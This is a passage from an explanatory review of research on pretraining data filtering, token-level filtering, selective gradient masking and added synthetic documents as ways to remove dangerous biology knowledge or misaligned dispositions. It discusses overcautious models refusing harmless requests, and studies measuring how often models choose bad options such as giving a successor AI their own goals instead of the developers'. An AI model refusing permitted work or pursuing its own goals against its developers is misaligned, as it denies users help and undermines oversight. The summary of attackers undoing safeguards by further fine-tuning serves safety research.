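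Corrective examples can also make a model too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues found in 2023 that adding a few hundred safety examples to the fine-tuning data made LLaMA models much safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. Such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. The EM rate doesn't capture this problem, because a polite refusal counts as a coherent and aligned answer.

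Epifano's corrections did not increase refusals, at least on the questions tested. A search for typical refusal phrases in each model's 1,120 answers found 71 to 80 matches after training on the corrected medical answers, and 52 to 58 after training on correct answers to other medical questions. The original model had 124, and the models trained on ordinary chat had 139 to 151. The instructions for writing the corrections may have helped, since they asked for real advice instead of a referral to a doctor. A developer who corrects a model with refusals should also train it on helpful answers to harmless requests that look similar, and hold back some requests of both kinds for testing.

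## What does filtering before pretraining achieve, and what does it cost?

Most of the behaviours that survived deletion were dispositions, meaning tendencies to act in a certain way, such as validating a user's feelings. A model can pick up a disposition from many texts, none of which teaches it directly. But if the result of an obscure experiment is missing from the training data, the model can't state it without guessing it or inferring it from other facts. Deletion should therefore work much better against precise knowledge, provided it happens before pretraining, because models learn most of their facts during pretraining.

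### A model without dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, so they needed a safeguard that would survive attempts to undo it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data.

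The full filter has two stages. The first uses a list of key terms that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. It keeps any training document with fewer than two of these terms, so about 92 per cent of documents need no further checking. A small classifier then scores the rest, and the filter removes those above a threshold. The classifier needed less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

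The strictest filtering used only the word list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining data and 9.4 per cent of the mid-training data. For a second model, the word list alone filtered the pretraining data, and both stages filtered the mid-training data, removing only 5 per cent of it. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

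O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test, but a model that knows no biology can score 46 per cent on it by always picking the longest answer, when chance is 25 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model sees each option separately, and the option it gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability.

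They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which corrects the model after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains adapters so that dangerous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for other text stay much the same. Without further training, the two methods did about equally well. Circuit breaking lowered scores more on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering lowered them more on the harder version.

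When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on dangerous documents, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, while earlier safeguards typically fail within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. Ordinary articles are unlikely to have taught the models this biology, so circuit breaking had probably suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

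A filtered model can still learn the subject from documents an attacker supplies. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of training can probably run several thousand. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good documents, since the documents and questions used in this research cost more than $200,000 to make. The models were also small, and even the unfiltered one scored only about 50 per cent on the original test, so the filter had limited knowledge to keep out.

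### Information in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other. But no model withstood an attack that combined further training with the abstract.

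This matters for any model that can search the web, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little, since a person could do the same search without it. A company that keeps its model's weights private could even use the weakness, by training the model without the dangerous material and giving trusted users access to a database that contains it.

As a kind of replacement, O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information, then added the results to the mid-training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. They suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess some answers. Replacing bad medical advice helped in Epifano's work because the new answers showed the model how to behave. New documents don't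 have that benefit when the aim is to keep the model ignorant of their subject.

### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic's filter covered chemical and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. With their best filter, accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent.

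They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction, because they count only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%.

About two-thirds of the measurable knowledge therefore remained. Each score had a margin of error of 0.4 points, so the drop is probably real. Scores on general knowledge, science, code, prose and mathematics did not fall significantly. These results are for one of several thresholds that Chen and colleagues tried, so they may look slightly better than the results of a fresh test would. Chen and colleagues did not determine how quickly further training would bring the knowledge back.

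O'Brien and colleagues got closer to chance, but the two studies used different models, data and questions. The word list in *Deep Ignorance* may also have caught more because it removed so much. Another team reports that it caught 98 per cent of the dangerous documents, but that only 44 per cent of what it removed was dangerous.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is dangerous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, filters individual tokens instead. Short passages may matter, since an early OpenAI model learned some French from occasional French phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

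Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. They labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI used to find the "toxic persona" latent. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical latents, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. They trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it on the pretraining data.

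They tried two ways of handling a flagged token. Loss masking leaves the token in the text but doesn't train the model to predict it, as Masud and Parvez did with bad medical advice. Removal also masks the loss, and replaces the token with a blank marker so the model never sees it. The model then can't learn anything from the medical words, but the sentences around them have gaps.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford asked how much computation the filter had wasted. Suppose a filtered model trained with computation C reaches a certain loss on medical text, and an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with computation C*. The slowdown is then

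C ÷ C*.

The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering slowed the learning of medicine more in larger models. With document filtering, the largest model used about 30 times the computation an unfiltered model would have needed to learn as much medicine. With token removal, it used more than 7,000 times as much. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, but not in other subjects.

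Here filtering became more effective as models improved, the opposite of what Jeff Wu had expected. But Wu was thinking of racist text, which is closer to a disposition. These models were also small, so the trend may not hold for much larger ones.

They also compared filtering with an unlearning method called RMU, which trains a finished model to give random activations on the unwanted subject while keeping its other activations the same. They then trained every model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model treated with RMU needed a thirteenth as much text as the one with tokens removed, and two-thirds as much as the one with documents removed. RMU had made the model worse at medicine before this training, but that score was a poor guide to how long the effect would last. The gap between RMU and filtering was wider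 in larger models.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Every filter misses some documents, and filtering alone does not stop the model from learning from them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) keep the dangerous text in the training data but try to confine what the model learns from it to a small set of weights, which they then delete. They call this method selective gradient masking.

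Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject and sorts the text into three groups:

| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Training changes them | Training leaves them alone |
| Labelled as harmless | Switched off | Training changes them |
| Unlabelled | Training changes them | Training changes them |

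The second row teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. When training ends, the developer sets those weights to zero.

The method tolerates missing labels because unlabelled dangerous text also tends to change the reserved weights more than the others. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the method, calls this absorption. It probably happens because the reserved weights already help the model predict such text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

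Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They deliberately left about 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, 20 per cent of it, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million tokens. If they had instead used a filter that missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights in larger models than in smaller ones, though the largest model in this comparison was tiny.

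Their more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They compared the method with a weak filter, which removed articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The new method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter at the same level of general knowledge. It also kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the strict filter did.

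The method slowed relearning no more than strict filtering did. Both models needed 350 steps of further training to recover the lost biology, compared with 325 after the weak filter and 50 after RMU. The method also makes training 5 to 6 per cent less efficient, and Shilov and colleagues expect it to have the same weakness as filtering when the information is in the prompt. However, it has the practical advantage of producing two models from a single training run, one with the dangerous knowledge for trusted users and one without it.

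### Text about badly behaved AI

Dispositions are harder to remove, even by filtering before pretraining. The internet contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them might learn that an AI is supposed to act that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is better to remove such text or to add text about AI systems that behave well.

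They trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance* on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents, removing most discussion of AI, good or bad, along with text about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000. For other models, they kept the original text and added artificial documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. These included news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI makes either the good or the bad choice when the stakes are high.

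The test gave each model thousands of similar choices. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can give it either the developers' goals or its own. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, which included supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and many safety examples. They tested the finished models again with several system prompts. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option in scenarios like those in the artificial documents:

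| Pretraining data | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Good AI added | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Text about AI removed, good AI added | 4.2% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Bad AI added | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad AI added in mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |

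Removing the text about AI lowered the rate of unwanted behaviour, but adding good examples lowered it far more. Before post-training, the filter lowered the rate by about 14 percentage points and the good examples lowered it by about 35. After post-training, the filter's effect was ten points with one prompt and six with the other, while the good examples lowered the rate by 24 to 29 points.

Tice and colleagues wrote the artificial documents around the test scenarios, so the models may have just memorised the right answers. To check this, the researchers kept back 1,503 textbook-based questions for which they had written no documents. Before post-training, the bad-choice rate on these questions was 40 per cent with all the original text, 22 per cent with the filter and 6 per cent with the good examples. The improvement therefore extended to new scenarios, at least of the same general kind.

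Adding fiction with kind and reliable AI characters was much less effective than adding documents about high-stakes choices. The good examples also failed to protect models against emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues later trained them on harmful data.

A model that chose at random would pick the bad option half the time, so the unfiltered model's 44.7 per cent may partly reflect random choice rather than a consistent preference. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and their margins of error cover only variation in the wording of the questions. In the test, the model chooses between two written options, which may not predict what a more capable model would do when it can act.

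### The costs

A filter usually removes good text along with the bad. Shilov and colleagues report a precision of 44% for the word list in *Deep Ignorance*, which means that 56 of every 100 removed documents were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues saw no damage on general tests but warn that losing so much text could affect a model in ways these tests don't measure. Damage is most likely in subjects close to the filtered one, as with biology in Rathi and Radford's models. Filtering single tokens reduces this loss but does not eliminate it.

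This problem is worse for developers with poor labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold so the filter catches nearly everything related to the subject. A large enough model can still learn much of the lost harmless material from the remaining text. But the strictest filters made models worse in every subject, and the developer has to pay for the extra training.

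The larger expense is training the model again from scratch. Tice and colleagues say one of their models took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000, to train. That is far less than a leading commercial model costs, but it was still too much for them to repeat each run with different random seeds.

Adding text is much more flexible than filtering because it can be done late in training with little compute, and no method of deleting text that a model has already learned from takes as little. Tice and colleagues took a model that had finished mid-training and trained it on another billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent as many as in the original run. Half of these tokens were about well-behaved AI. Before post-training, this model chose the bad option only 0.9 per cent of the time. After post-training, with the prompt that called it helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9.4 per cent, almost the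 same as for the model that had seen such text throughout.

Adding the good examples lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points, while filtering lowered them by about one. Each version had only one run, so some of this may be chance.

A third drawback is that the model understands less about whatever the filter removed. Before post-training, Tice and colleagues' filtered model scored higher than their unfiltered one on personality tests for unpleasant traits such as narcissism. They suggest that it had learned little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could still tell medical text from other text, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but training it to answer one kind and refuse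 another would be harder.

### When bad data makes correction easier

Poor understanding is a particular problem with toxic language, because a model may need to recognise an insult to avoid it. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, Longpre and colleagues reported in 2023 that models whose training data contained less toxic text produced less of it, but were worse at recognising it and harder to train to respond well to toxic requests.

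Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained 1-billion-parameter versions of Olmo on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. As expected, a higher proportion of toxic text made the models more toxic before any correction. But it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards, with less damage to the models' general abilities.

Their explanation concerns how the model represents toxicity. One of their correction methods, inference-time intervention, shifts the model's activations while it is writing. In its simplest form, the shift is

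h → h − αv,

where h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1 that represents toxicity, and α is the size of the shift. Suppose that some useful ability depends on another direction u, also of length 1. The shift then changes the activation along u by −α(v·u). If the two directions are at right angles, v·u is zero and the ability is unaffected. If they are 60 degrees apart, half of the shift spills over into it. Li and colleagues found that toxicity overlapped less with other features in models that had seen more toxic text, so a correction could target it more precisely.

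A developer therefore can't judge deletion and correction separately. Filtering may improve the model before correction but make the correction less effective, so the filtered model can end up worse than an unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues saw something like this when filtering raised the rate at which their safety-trained models complied with harmful requests.

Tice and colleagues found a similar effect using a prompt that called the model an AI assistant. The filtered model made bad choices about 31 per cent of the time both before and after post-training. The rate for the model that had read extra stories about bad AI throughout its training fell from 50.8 to 26.8 per cent, which was lower than the filtered model's. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

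Timing seems to matter, though. A model that saw the extra stories about bad AI only in mid-training still made more bad choices after post-training than the model trained on the original text. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation, and they ran each version only once, so they can't rule out chance. A developer who added bad text to make a model easier to correct could easily make it worse.

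Li and colleagues' finding is also limited to toxicity in small models. It may not apply to every kind of corrective training, because inference-time intervention changes the activations without retraining the weights. A model that has learned to recognise toxicity can also produce it if someone undoes the correction.

The finding probably doesn't apply to precise knowledge. To reconcile their results with those of Maini and Li, O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model may need to understand a bad disposition to resist it, but doesn't need dangerous facts to withhold them. Rathi and Radford's results support the second part. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its pretraining data refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to separate familiar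 words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words, so a model can't recognize it that way.

However, the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. So the way a developer filters the data can make later training harder, even when the aim is to remove knowledge.

For dispositions, a developer may be able to get the benefit of bad examples by presenting them alongside a better choice. Many of Tice and colleagues' good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and explains why it rejects it. Once these documents were in the data, filtering out the other text about AI made little further difference. With the prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the final rate was 7.3 per cent with the filter and 9.3 per cent without it.
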